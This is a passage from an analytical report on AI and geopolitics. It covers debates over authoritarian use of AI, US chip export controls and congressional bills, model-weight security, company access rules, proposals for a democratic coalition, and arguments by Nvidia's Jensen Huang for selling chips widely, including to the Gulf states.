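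Amodei doubts that a balance of power would last if several countries had comparable AI for defence, because the leader could pull away. He also argues that such a balance would not be enough, because evenly matched powers could still repress their own people, like the three superstates in George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, which cannot defeat each other but keep total control at home.

A democratic lead in AI would not necessarily help people living under authoritarian governments. Amodei hopes that a dominant coalition of democracies could contain autocracies and limit their abuses of AI. Aschenbrenner instead proposes that the United States, once it is clearly winning, offer China a share of the peaceful benefits and a promise not to interfere in Chinese affairs, in exchange for limits on the spread of superintelligence and rules on its safety. That deal might prevent a war, but it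 would leave the Communist Party free to use whatever AI it had on its own people.

### Whether authoritarian states are more dangerous abroad

Nathan J. Robinson, the editor of the magazine *Current Affairs*, disagrees with how Amodei judges which countries are dangerous. He argues that "authoritarian" describes how a country governs its own people and does not mean that it threatens anyone else. He thinks other countries should ask whether it is aggressive. He notes that Amodei himself expects the Chinese people to suffer most from the Communist Party's use of AI. Robinson also fears that treating China as an enemy could set off the arms race that Amodei wants to avoid.

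Research on regime type and war partly supports him. Its best-known finding, called the democratic peace, is that established democracies almost never fight wars against each other. The political scientist Jack Levy wrote in 1988 that this came as close as anything to an empirical law in international relations. But democracies often fight other kinds of states, and most studies find that overall they go to war about as often as other countries. So the democratic peace suggests that the United States and China would be less likely to fight if both were democracies. It doesn't show that an authoritarian China will attack others, or that a democracy with a decisive lead would leave China alone.

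Researchers also disagree about the cause of the democratic peace. In *Polities and Peace* (1995), Henry Farber and Joanne Gowa found that democracies were significantly less likely to fight each other only after 1945, when many of them were allied against the Soviet Union. Immanuel Kant had argued in 1795 that citizens would hesitate to approve a war if they had to fight and pay for it. If Kant was right, AI could weaken this peace, because voters risk much less when their country sends drones.

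Democracies' past wars give other countries reason to worry. Britain, France and Israel attacked Egypt in 1956, and the United States and Britain invaded Iraq in 2003 over weapons that turned out not to exist. In *Covert Regime Change* (2018), Lindsey O'Rourke counted 64 covert and six overt American attempts to replace foreign governments between 1947 and 1989, some of them against elected leaders. Dan Reiter and Allan Stam found in *Democracies at War* (2002) that democracies had won more than 90% of the wars they started since 1816, compared with about 60% for dictatorships, partly because democratic leaders are cautious about starting wars they might lose. A decisive lead in AI would give those leaders much less reason to be cautious.

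Dictatorships made several of the clearest attempts since 1945 to take over a whole neighbouring country, including North Korea's invasion of the South in 1950, Iraq's of Kuwait in 1990 and Russia's of Ukraine in 2022. China has not fought a major war since it invaded Vietnam in 1979, so its recent record is more peaceful than that of the United States. But China has never ruled out taking Taiwan by force, and a government's behaviour when it is weak may be a poor guide to what it would do with a decisive advantage.

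How likely a country is to start military disputes seems to depend more on what kind of dictatorship it has than on whether it has one. In *Strongmen and Straw Men* (2012), Jessica Weeks compared how often different regimes started such disputes between 1946 and 1999. Civilian regimes whose leaders answered to a party elite started them about as rarely as democracies did, while military juntas and regimes dominated by one man started them more often. China after Mao belonged to the more peaceful group, but it may no longer, since Xi Jinping has abolished presidential term limits and removed many senior generals.

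Weeks's finding suggests a reply to Robinson. If AI let a ruler do without the officials and officers whose cooperation he now needs, it would also free him from the people best placed to talk him out of a war, so a country's internal order would affect its neighbours after all. The same reasoning applies to a democracy whose president could fight without the consent of the legislature or the army, so it supports limits on personal power in every country, as well as suspicion of China.

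### Conquest, coercion and exported repression

Warnings about an authoritarian lead often combine three fears that require different evidence. Conquest is the most extreme and depends on the most conditions. The leading country would need a very large advantage, enough factories to exploit it, a way around nuclear weapons and a ruler willing to take the risk. Aschenbrenner thinks this combination is likely enough to plan for, but each condition is uncertain, and most depend on AI far more advanced than today's.

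Coercing a country would require much less than defeating it in war. A state with better AI could threaten to shut down another country's power grid, steal its leaders' secrets or cut off services its firms rely on. Amodei suggests that AI surveillance and propaganda alone might let one state take over another without any clear moment to respond. States already use milder pressure. China blocked Lithuanian goods in 2021 after Lithuania let Taiwan open an office under its own name, and the United States pressures countries by restricting their access to dollar payments. Export controls on chips are another form of this pressure, so countries aligned with neither side may fear depending on either.

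The third fear is that repressive technology will spread to other regimes. Amodei thinks AI-enabled totalitarianism could become the default in autocracies that buy surveillance systems from China. These buyers need only a system that is cheap and good enough, so the danger doesn't depend on which country leads in AI. If monitoring the messages of a billion people takes about 8,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a dictator with ten million subjects would need about 80, which fit in ten ordinary servers. Keeping China from leading would do little to protect those ten million people unless it also left Chinese firms with less to sell.

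## Proposals for restricting access and for democratic control

The restrictions in force today are mostly American, and most of them concern chips. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces the American rules and licenses exports. It claims authority over advanced chips made with American technology or software, wherever the factory is. A Taiwanese company makes Nvidia's best chips, but the BIS still decides who may buy them.

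### Chips and the machines that make them

The first broad controls came on 7 October 2022. They covered advanced AI chips, tools for making them and goods for supercomputers, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which updated them. Selling any of these to China required a licence, which officials would normally refuse under a policy called a presumption of denial.

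The rules measure a chip by its total processing performance (TPP). TPP is how many trillion operations the chip can do per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works with. Nvidia's H200 does about 1,980 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800.

The limit in 2022 was 4,800, just below the score of Nvidia's A100, but it applied only to chips that could also exchange data with other chips very fast. Nvidia slowed that connection and kept selling to China. In October 2023 the BIS dropped the connection test. Nvidia then designed the H20, which scored less than half the limit but had fast memory, which helps greatly in running trained models.

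In December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security tightened its rules on chipmaking machines in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). It exempted toolmakers in Japan and the Netherlands from the broadest new controls because their governments had their own rules.

The Biden administration's last and most ambitious measure was the AI diffusion rule of January 2025, which covered the whole world. Eighteen close allies could buy nearly as many chips as they liked, while countries under a US arms embargo, such as China and Russia, could buy almost none. Most other countries got a national allowance equivalent to about 50,000 H100 chips up to 2027. Data-centre operators could get a separate allowance if they met the ownership, staffing and computer security requirements listed in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public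 Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). The countries given national allowances included democracies such as Poland, Portugal and Switzerland, as well as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates.

The Trump administration withdrew the rule on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), the administration objected that the rule's requirements were burdensome and that putting dozens of countries in a second tier harmed relations with them.

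### The H200 decision

In December 2025 President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25% of the revenue. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) implemented the decision on 15 January. Officials would review applications case by case if the chip's performance score was below 21,000 and its memory speed was below a set limit.

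| Chip | TPP | Multiple of the 2022 limit | Policy on exports to China since January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 5,000 | 1.04 | Case by case |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,800 | 3.3 | Case by case |
| AMD MI325X | 20,900 | 4.4 | Case by case |
| Nvidia B200 (Blackwell generation) | 36,000 | 7.5 | Presumption of denial |

To qualify, the seller has to meet several conditions:

- Its shipments of the chip to China can't exceed half of what it has shipped for use in the United States.
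- The exports must not delay any American customer's order or take up factory capacity that American customers need.
- An independent laboratory in the United States has to test samples from each shipment.
- The buyer has to screen its own customers, so that banned parties can't use the chips remotely.

These conditions mostly protect the American lead. They do much less to prevent repression, since a government needs far fewer chips to watch its citizens than to compete with American laboratories. If about 8,000 H100s could read everything a billion people write or say, a limit of half the American supply would not prevent this. The BIS's reasoning is also about relative strength, since it wants to keep China's computing capacity from exceeding America's.

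The rule also treats a Chinese company's application differently depending on where the chips will go. Officials review applications for H200s case by case if the data centre is in Shanghai, but presume denial if it is in Kuala Lumpur.

The government collects its 25% as an import duty, because the chips have to enter the United States for testing before they go abroad. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and RegFollower, a regulatory news site, reports that Trump's earlier idea of taking a share of revenue worried legal experts. On 14 January, Trump imposed a 25% tariff on certain advanced chips not intended for American use, as described in White & Case's *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff* (2026). A company that imports H200s and then sends them to China may therefore have to pay it, according to the National Law Review.

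By 11 May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. The approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, both of which the Pentagon now lists as Chinese military companies. No chips had been delivered by that date, so the approvals had not added to China's computing power. Nvidia has since halted H200 shipments to China.

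### The bills before Congress

The BIS made the H200 change without first asking for public comment, which US export law allows, and without a vote in Congress. A later administration could reverse the change the same way, or go further. Three bills would put some restrictions into law, so a president could not remove them alone.

In November 2026 a scandal over Nvidia's links with Megaspeed, a Singapore company that allegedly helped supply restricted chips to China, gave the bills new momentum. Eastland reported that Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval they needed, agreed on 3 December to include them in the annual defence bill. Both chambers still had to pass the final package, but Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

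The **AI Overwatch Act** would ban sales of chips as good as Nvidia's Blackwells to China and other countries of concern. Lau and colleagues described the ban on 1 December as permanent, but Eastland, writing after Scott's decision, put it at 18 months or more. Eastland says the ban would not cover the H200, which is a generation older. The bill would also give Congress a larger role in reviewing changes to export rules, and the White House added provisions on overseas data centres, according to The Korea Times.

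Trump has repeatedly said that China should not get Blackwells, so at first the ban would mainly stop him or a successor from changing course. Nvidia already sells a newer generation, Vera Rubin. If the limit stayed where it is, the ban's effect would grow because each new generation would widen the gap between what American and Chinese customers could buy. With a ban of only 18 months, the gap would have much less time to grow.

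The Chip Security Act would require exported AI chips to have a way to report their location or let the seller keep track of stock. Asher Brass and Onni Aarne proposed one method in *Location Verification for AI Chips* (2024). A server at a known place sends the chip a coded message and times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip can't be more than 1,000 kilometres away. A slow reply is less informative because network congestion could have caused the delay.

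Chipmakers would have to tell the government if they suspected that chips had reached a banned user, according to The Straits Times' *Tougher curbs on AI chip sales to China likely*. Nvidia and other companies had called tracking untested and possibly infeasible, but days before the deal in Congress, Nvidia said it would require some cloud companies outside the United States to run its own location software. Tracking can reveal smuggled chips but can't show how legally sold chips are used.

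Under the **Match Act**, American officials would first negotiate with allies, mainly the Netherlands and Japan, over matching US restrictions on chipmaking machines. If that failed, the administration would have to impose US controls on those countries' companies. ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced machines, expects about 20% of its revenue this year to come from China, so the Dutch government has a reason to resist.

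An earlier version of the bill would have banned ASML's staff from maintaining restricted machines already in China, but the latest version would let them do so with American permission. The maintenance rules could matter as much as the limits on new machines, since existing machines need regular repairs and spare parts. If officials usually granted permission, Chinese factories could keep running their current machines for years.

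### Remote access

Export law covers goods, so a Chinese company that can't buy a chip may still be able to rent one abroad. The Remote Access Security Act would give the Commerce Department authority over such rentals. The House passed it in January 2026, but the Senate had not voted on it by November. According to The Straits Times, it could affect Nvidia more directly than any other bill then before Congress.

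On 16 November the BIS released a rule, effective 19 November, that restricts compute rentals by controlling chip exports. Anyone who exports advanced chips, or passes them on abroad, now needs a licence if they know the chips are going to a data centre that rents a lot of compute to companies headquartered in China or any other country under a US arms embargo. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains the rule.

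Under the rule, a seller has to get information on how the data centre checks its customers, including who owns or controls them. If the data centre won't provide it, the seller has to resolve the problem before shipping anything. The restriction also applies after delivery. For example, an operator in Malaysia who bought chips for local customers will need permission to rent them to a Chinese company later. Data centres that were already serving such companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence.

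"A lot of compute" means more than 12 million TPP, counted across all sites that share work. That is about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Training a leading model would take far more chips than that, but 750 could process everything that about 90 million people write or say. A company might also rent 700 chips from each of several unconnected operators. This would work poorly for training one large model, because the chips have to exchange data constantly, but it would work well for running many copies of a finished model. The threshold therefore does more to address the danger of dominance than the danger of surveillance.

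The BIS exempted compute that companies use only for commercial recommender systems, which suggest products or content to users. The exemption makes sense if the aim is to stop China from training advanced AI. But it would seem odd to someone who, like Amodei, thinks the Chinese Communist Party uses TikTok's recommendations for propaganda.

The same rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the BIS sees a higher risk that buyers will pass them on. American companies can still send chips to their own data centres there if the seller reports each month on what it ships. Exports to the United Arab Emirates also need licences, except for deals among approved companies, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

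Courts may have to decide how far the rule reaches. BIS says some earlier deals, in which a Chinese company was the main remote user of a data centre, already broke the law, and it tells the companies involved to report themselves. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls some of BIS's claims about past deals contestable. Because the rule applies to exports, it probably doesn't cover a Chinese company that rents chips in Virginia, since those chips have never left the United States. The Remote Access Security Act could close that gap.

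### Securing model weights

According to Steptoe's *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls* (2025), the diffusion rule would have imposed the first export controls on model weights. The controls would have covered closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations and exempted open-weight models. The BIS never enforced them and formally removed them in November 2026.

Export controls on model weights would stop a company from sending them to a data centre in a restricted country but wouldn't stop spies from stealing them, so proposals against theft focus on computer security. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND, a US research organisation, identified 38 distinct ways to steal weights, from bribing staff to exploiting unknown software flaws. They set out five levels of security, the lowest enough to stop amateurs and the highest meant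 to withstand the most capable states. They thought a company would need help from national-security agencies to reach the highest level.

Their main recommendations are that a company keep few copies of the weights, let few employees access them, and use hardware that keeps them encrypted even while the model is running. The company can also limit how fast data leaves the system. The weights of a trillion-parameter model take up about a terabyte at one byte per parameter. If no more than a megabyte can leave each second, a thief needs more than 11 days to copy them all, and the company has that long to notice. Anthropic adopted such a limit in May 2025, as part of security measures aimed mainly at criminals and other non-state attackers.

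Security of this kind costs money and slows research, because staff can no longer copy a model whenever they want to test something. Companies are reluctant to adopt it if their competitors don't, which is the usual argument for a legal requirement. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to publish how they protect unreleased weights, but it doesn't set a minimum standard for that protection.

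### Company rules on who may use AI services

AI companies decide for themselves which countries to serve. Anthropic already prohibited use of its services in China, but found that Chinese companies were getting access through subsidiaries elsewhere. To close that route, in September 2025 it barred firms with majority owners in places it does not serve. One reason it gives is that these customers could use its models to develop applications for hostile militaries and intelligence services. Another is that they could use distillation, which means training their own models on the outputs of Anthropic's.

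OpenAI and Google restrict access mainly by the customer's location. OpenAI lists the countries it supports, and in July 2024 it began blocking developers in China who had been connecting to its models directly. Microsoft, which also sells OpenAI's models, kept serving eligible business customers in China from data centres outside the country. Google doesn't offer its Gemini models in mainland China. Anthropic's ownership rule makes it much easier to exclude a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore than a location rule does.

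An ownership rule also excludes customers who seem harmless. As written, Anthropic's rule would exclude Volvo Cars, a Swedish company whose majority owner, Geely, is Chinese. The rule excludes only the authoritarian governments that Anthropic considers hostile. Anthropic's list of supported countries has included Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, which are also authoritarian.

Companies can also restrict access based on how customers use their products. In October 2025 OpenAI said it had closed accounts apparently linked to the Chinese government, whose users had asked ChatGPT for help with proposals for monitoring social media. OpenAI doesn't serve China, so monitoring use caught people whom its location restrictions had missed. But companies can change their rules about use suddenly. In February 2025 Google dropped its 2018 promise not to build surveillance technology that violates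 international norms.

### Rules on what the technology is for

Many human-rights groups prefer that decisions about a sale depend on what the buyer will do with the product. Three kinds of rule already take this approach: licences for surveillance technology, blacklists of companies, and checks on the buyer.

The European Union has the broadest licensing rule. Since 2021, exporters have needed a licence for surveillance technology, even if it is not on a control list, if the authorities tell them it may be used for internal repression or serious human-rights abuses. Exporters who discover such a risk themselves must report it. But the rule covers only technology designed for covert surveillance, so it may not apply to ordinary street cameras.

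Amnesty International had pressed for a strong rule on such sales. In *Out of Control* (2020), it found that French, Swedish and Dutch companies had sold face-recognition systems, cameras and emotion-recognition software to Chinese public-security bodies and research institutes that work with them. These sales would have been legal under rules that considered only military use. They also count against the idea that the technology is safe as long as democracies control it, because the sellers were companies in democracies.

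The United States relies more on blacklists. In October 2019 the BIS put 28 organisations on its Entity List, so anyone selling them American goods needs a licence. They included police bodies in Xinjiang and eight companies, among them the camera maker Hikvision and the face-recognition company SenseTime. The BIS cited the repression of Uyghurs and other Muslim minorities. In 2021 it added NSO Group, an Israeli company whose spyware governments had used against journalists and activists. A rule based on country would not have covered NSO, since Israel is a US ally that holds free elections.

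A blacklisted company can avoid restrictions by setting up a new company to buy for it. In September 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended its restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed firms. Anthropic had made a similar change to its own restrictions that month. Within weeks, during a trade truce with China, BIS suspended the extension until 9 November 2026 (BIS, 2025).

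Officials can also check on a buyer in person, before or after a sale. They need the host government's cooperation, so in October 2022 the BIS adopted a penalty for obstruction. If a government blocks a check for 60 days, the BIS puts the buyer on a list of companies it can't verify, and after another 60 days it can move the buyer to the Entity List. A visit is a good way to confirm that a machine is where it should be, but it reveals little about how an AI chip is used, since the same chip might process medical scans in the morning and police files in the afternoon.

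Rules on use therefore work best for products with a narrow purpose, such as spyware or face recognition, and for services where the seller can watch what customers do. They also have less effect on China than on most other authoritarian countries, because China has its own large surveillance industry. Rules based on country cover more, but they affect a hospital in Shanghai as much as a police force in Xinjiang. The two kinds of rules can be combined. For example, a seller could refuse to sell its best chips to China and still have to ask how a police ministry in another country plans to use a face-recognition system.

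### A coalition of democracies

Restrictions only slow a rival down, and some advocates also have a plan for using the time. In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei proposed an "entente" in which democracies would secure their supply of chips, develop AI quickly, and keep chips and chipmaking tools from their adversaries. Their lead would give them military superiority and let them offer the benefits of powerful AI to more and more countries in exchange for support. Eventually even their worst adversaries would be better off accepting the offer than continuing to compete.

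In January 2026 he said more about confronting autocracies than about the offer. He wants democracies' intelligence services to use AI to "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside", and prioritizes arming democracies under attack, such as Ukraine and Taiwan.

Cullen O'Keefe, a lawyer who studies AI policy, proposed a more formal arrangement in *Chips for Peace* (2024). Member countries would regulate advanced AI at home to keep it safe and share its benefits widely, especially with countries that would otherwise miss out. They would also use tools such as export controls to stop outsiders from undercutting these commitments. The United States and its allies have the leverage to start such a system because they dominate the supply of advanced chips.

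The name recalls Atoms for Peace, President Eisenhower's 1953 offer to share civilian nuclear technology. That programme helped create the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors still check that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. But India made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes, with heavy water from the United States. Suppliers can't easily take back a reactor or a chip. A coalition could reduce this risk by sharing AI as a service, which it can cut off. But the countries receiving it would then depend on the coalition's goodwill, and many of them want to avoid that.

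Amodei's coalition would expect its partners to support a strategy of promoting democracy. That strategy threatens dictators' hold on power, so a dictator would probably join only if he had no better choice. O'Keefe's safety commitments would be much easier to accept, because a dictator has his own reasons not to want AI that helps terrorists make a virus. But he could keep those commitments and still use AI to watch every citizen, so O'Keefe's plan is less likely to protect people under authoritarian rule, even though their governments are more likely to join it.

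Neither plan settles who would judge whether a country qualified. Under a strict standard that admitted only countries V-Dem rates as liberal democracies, the coalition could include Germany, Japan and Taiwan but not Britain or the United States. Under a looser standard, members would have to decide what to do if one of them fell below it, perhaps after it had bought a large number of chips.

In practice the United States would have the most say, since it can block most sales of advanced chips on its own. It has not consistently used that power to favour democracies. The current rules rely on an arms-embargo list that leaves out Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, and in November 2025 the Commerce Department approved sales of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell-generation chips to one company in each country.

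From 1949 to 1994 the United States and its allies coordinated their controls on exports to communist countries through a committee called CoCom, in which every member had a veto over exceptions. Portugal was a member while it was a dictatorship, and Greece while a military junta ruled it, because both sided with the West. A coalition on AI would face the same temptation to admit authoritarian allies, especially if one offered cheap electricity for data centres.

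### An international taboo

Amodei also wants a worldwide norm against the worst uses of AI, which would apply regardless of who had the chips. Democracies would first ban mass surveillance and propaganda at home, then use that precedent to persuade others. He argues that some large-scale surveillance and propaganda using powerful AI, and certain offensive uses of fully autonomous weapons, should count as crimes against humanity.

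International law defines crimes against humanity as acts such as murder, torture or persecution that form part of a widespread or systematic attack on civilians. The treaty of the International Criminal Court does not list surveillance among these acts. Prosecutors could perhaps already charge officials who used it to pick out an ethnic group for imprisonment, but monitoring a whole population without further abuse would be very hard to fit under the current definition. States could amend the treaty, though the change would bind only members that accepted it. They could also raise surveillance in the United Nations negotiations planned for 2028 and 2029 on a separate treaty on crimes against humanity.

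Such a crime would be harder to prosecute than to define. China, Russia and the United States don't belong to the International Criminal Court. The UN Security Council can refer crimes in non-member countries to the court, but any of the three can veto a referral. A ruler whose country has a permanent seat on the council, or an ally with one, would have little to fear from the court while in power.

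Amodei is generally sceptical of international cooperation on AI. He makes an exception for biological weapons, because even dictatorships do not want massive bioterrorist attacks. Rulers have less reason to accept his proposed taboo, which asks them to give up something that helps them stay in power. They also would not face retaliation in kind for breaking it, a threat that has helped discourage countries from using chemical weapons against each other. Syria's government killed hundreds of its own people with sarin in 2013, although nearly every country condemned such weapons.

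A taboo might still influence people other than the ruler. Companies might refuse to supply a system that could expose their managers to prosecution, and officials who expected the regime to fall might hesitate to run it. If AI replaces most of those officials, fewer people will be left to hesitate, so the taboo would have to take hold early.

Amodei also describes a stronger position, that people cannot accept autocracy at all once powerful AI exists, just as feudalism became unworkable after the industrial revolution. This position would reject a form of government, not just certain uses of AI. A dictator might agree to limits on surveillance if he thought other countries would then leave him alone, but he has no reason to support a norm that would require him to give up power.

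## The objection that selling AI widely serves democracies better

Some opponents of access restrictions share Amodei's goal of a world in which the United States and its allies lead in AI, but they think selling AI would achieve this better than withholding it. They argue that customers who build on American technology come to depend on it, that sales pay for research, and that refusing to sell leaves the market to a rival.

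Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has argued for years that selling AI widely serves democracies better. In *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December that the United States benefits most if the world builds its AI infrastructure on American technology. But he also said that America should get the most advanced chips first, and more of them than any other country.

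### Why selling might strengthen the seller

Most AI programmers learned on Nvidia's chips and programming platform, and a model tuned for those chips runs worse on others until engineers rework it. In an April 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that half the world's AI developers are in China. If they switched to chips from Huawei, Nvidia's main Chinese rival, the free models they release would run best on Huawei's hardware. A company in Egypt or Indonesia that wanted to use those models would then have a reason to buy Huawei chips.

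One argument for selling to China is that the revenue would fund more research at Nvidia. The company spent $12.9 billion on research and development in the year to January 2025, about 10% of its revenue. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, has put the Chinese AI market at $50 billion. If Nvidia won half of that market and spent the same share of the revenue on research, its research budget would grow by $2.5 billion a year. But Nvidia made a profit of about $73 billion in the year to January 2025, so a lack of money probably wasn't limiting its research.

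Smaller suppliers are less able to absorb lost sales. Matteo Crosignani and colleagues at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York (2024) found that export controls on Chinese firms cost their American suppliers a combined $130 billion in stock-market value. The suppliers stopped selling to those firms and generally didn't find new customers to replace them.

The third argument is that a ban protects Chinese chipmakers from competition. Huang said in October 2025 that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to zero (Ma, *Jensen Huang says Nvidia went from 95% market share in China*, 2025). Huawei can now sell to customers who would otherwise have bought from Nvidia, and use the money and experience to improve its chips. The Business Times' *Nvidia’s scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*, which is otherwise critical of Huang, calls this the strongest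 argument against the restrictions.

The objection has a precedent in satellite exports. In 1999 the United States began licensing exports of commercial satellites as if they were weapons, largely to keep the technology from China. European manufacturers then developed satellites advertised as free of restricted American parts, and sold some to China. Congress loosened the rules in 2012 but kept the ban on sales to China.

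*Beijing Wants to Lock Down AI. Washington Should Open It Up*, a July 2026 essay in The American Conservative, applies the same reasoning to AI models. A leader that sells widely should pull further ahead, because more users give it more feedback and more companies build products that work with its model. Foreign customers whom the United States turns away will buy AI from someone else.

US policy already follows part of this advice. In July 2025 President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to set up the American AI Exports Program, which invites groups of companies to offer foreign buyers a complete package of chips, data-centre equipment, models, security and applications. The government can support the packages it selects with loans, guarantees and diplomacy. Sellers must still follow export controls.

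The programme and the essay both leave room for denying AI to adversaries. The essay accepts restrictions where hostile governments are involved or the military uses are clear, and objects mainly to restricting everyone else. Someone could agree with it and still oppose selling any chips to China. Huang disagrees with Amodei on this point, because he wants to sell to China as well.

### Whether China would become dependent

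Amodei doesn't believe China would let itself depend on American chips. He wrote in January 2026 that China is determined to build its own chip industry whatever the United States does, and that selling it chips in the meantime only gives it "a big boost". The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026) reports some evidence for his view. According to an August filing by Nvidia, the Chinese government restricted purchases of some of the company's H200 chips after the US government decided to license their sale.

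Patel also pointed out that Apple and Tesla sold excellent phones and cars in China for years, and Chinese companies still learned to make their own. Huang replied that a driver can change brands in a day, whereas moving software to a new kind of chip takes a lot of time and money. Switching does take work, but Anthropic runs its models on chips from Nvidia, Amazon and Google, so a large AI company can do it if it has a good enough reason, and the Chinese government's wish to be self-sufficient is a strong reason.

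Huang's claims are also hard to reconcile. He told Patel that China already has plenty of chips, and enough cheap electricity to offset their lower quality by using more of them. Chinese companies would then have little need for Nvidia's chips, but if they do need them badly, selling them would help Chinese AI a lot. He could answer that a determined government can assemble enough inferior chips for a dangerous model, while most companies would still prefer Nvidia because it is easier to use. That answer is consistent, but it requires Chinese chips to be adequate for the most demanding projects while still falling short of what ordinary customers want.

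It would also be hard to keep China dependent on chips old enough to be safe to sell. Huang said in December 2025 that China wouldn't accept degraded chips, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Why is Nvidia’s CEO lobbying Republicans on AI chip sales to China?* (2025). Selling China better chips would leave the United States with a smaller lead.

A customer that depends on a supplier may still use the product however it likes. In 2020 The New York Times reported that a supercomputing centre in Urumqi, the capital of Xinjiang, used Intel and Nvidia chips to process surveillance footage. The companies' large market share did not protect the people being filmed, and both companies said they hadn't known of any misuse.

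A seller can threaten to cut off customers who depend on it. In 2019 the United States stopped Google from supplying its apps for new Huawei phones, and Huawei's phone sales outside China collapsed. But Huawei then developed its own operating system, and other Chinese companies saw that they could be cut off too. Each time a government uses this power, its customers have more reason to find another supplier.

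Amodei made his best-known attack on chip sales at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026. TechRadar quotes him comparing the sale of advanced chips to China to supplying North Korea with nuclear weapons "and bragging that Boeing made the casings". Boeing's casings would give the United States no control over how North Korea used the weapons, and the analogy implies the same about American technology in products sold to China.

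When Patel compared chips to nuclear bombs, Huang called the comparison "lunacy". It is a poor one, since chips also have peaceful uses such as reading medical scans. Patel then suggested enriched uranium, which can fuel a power station or a weapon. Huang rejected that too, and said one might as well call electricity a weapon. Uranium seems a fairer comparison than bombs or electricity, because what matters is how much the buyer has and what he does with it. It also suggests that the decision to sell should depend on the buyer, as countries routinely sell each other enriched uranium under inspection.

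Much of the disagreement is about timing. Amodei and Huang both expect China to make good chips eventually, but Amodei thinks AI may become powerful enough in the next few years for a temporary shortage in China to matter enormously. When Patel made this point, Huang asked which years were critical, then said that if the next few were, the world's models had better be built on American technology during them. Huang's concern about who supplies the world in 2040 matters more if AI develops slowly, but a large market share then would help little if Amodei is right about the speed.

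### The Gulf states

Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates are a harder case than China for both sides. They are monarchies that allow no organised opposition, but they are also American partners with the money and energy for very large data centres. American companies have made several large agreements there.

| Date | Companies | What they agreed |
|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | Microsoft and G42 (UAE) | Microsoft invests $1.5 billion and gets a board seat |
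| May 2025 | G42, OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia and others | A 1-gigawatt data centre in Abu Dhabi, on a campus planned to reach 5 gigawatts |
| May 2025 | Nvidia and Humain (Saudi Arabia) | Several hundred thousand chips over five years, starting with 18,000 |
| November 2025 | xAI and Humain | A data centre in Saudi Arabia of more than 500 megawatts |

Reuters reported in May 2025 that a preliminary agreement would let the UAE import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year. G42 would get a fifth of them, and American companies operating in the country would get the rest. That November, the Commerce Department licensed far fewer chips, up to 35,000 each for G42 and Humain.

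The safeguards mainly address China. Before the Microsoft deal, G42 agreed to remove Huawei equipment and sell its stakes in Chinese companies. The UAE promised to align its security rules with America's and to help pay for data centres in the United States at least as large as those at home. The November licences came with security and reporting requirements. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, argued that smuggling from such sites would be easy to detect, because the chips sit in two-tonne racks and an inspector could count them.

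Counting racks doesn't show an inspector what they are used for, so these safeguards do little to protect a dissident in Abu Dhabi. G42's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is also the UAE's national security adviser. If reading everything that ten million people write or say takes about 80 H100s, the UAE already had more than enough chips to monitor its population of about 11 million before any of the large deals. The deals therefore make little difference to that kind of repression. They matter more for uses that need a lot of compute, and for who would control the machines in a crisis.

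Amodei fears that a host government could seize a data centre. A government that did so would lose its supply of new chips, spare parts and models, and the machines would be out of date within a few years. This would ordinarily be a strong deterrent, but it would do little to deter a ruler who expects the next two years to be decisive. Data centres that serve the best models also hold copies of their weights, which a host's intelligence service might steal without seizing anything.

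Foreign enemies can also attack the machines. In March 2026, during the war with Iran, drones damaged Amazon data centres in the UAE and Bahrain.

Those who favour the deals reply that the Gulf states will build data centres with or without American help, and that it is better to have American operators there than Chinese ones. This protected-market argument is more persuasive for the Gulf states than for China, because they have no chip industry of their own. The quality of the Chinese alternative depends on how many chips Huawei can make. If Huawei can't supply hundreds of thousands, the United States could have asked for more in return, such as limits on how the police use the data centres.

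Investment from Gulf states raises a related problem for the AI companies. MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company that Sheikh Tahnoon also chairs, has invested in OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic. Qatar's sovereign wealth fund has also invested in Anthropic. In 2024 Anthropic had ruled out Saudi Arabia as a buyer for a block of its shares over national security concerns.

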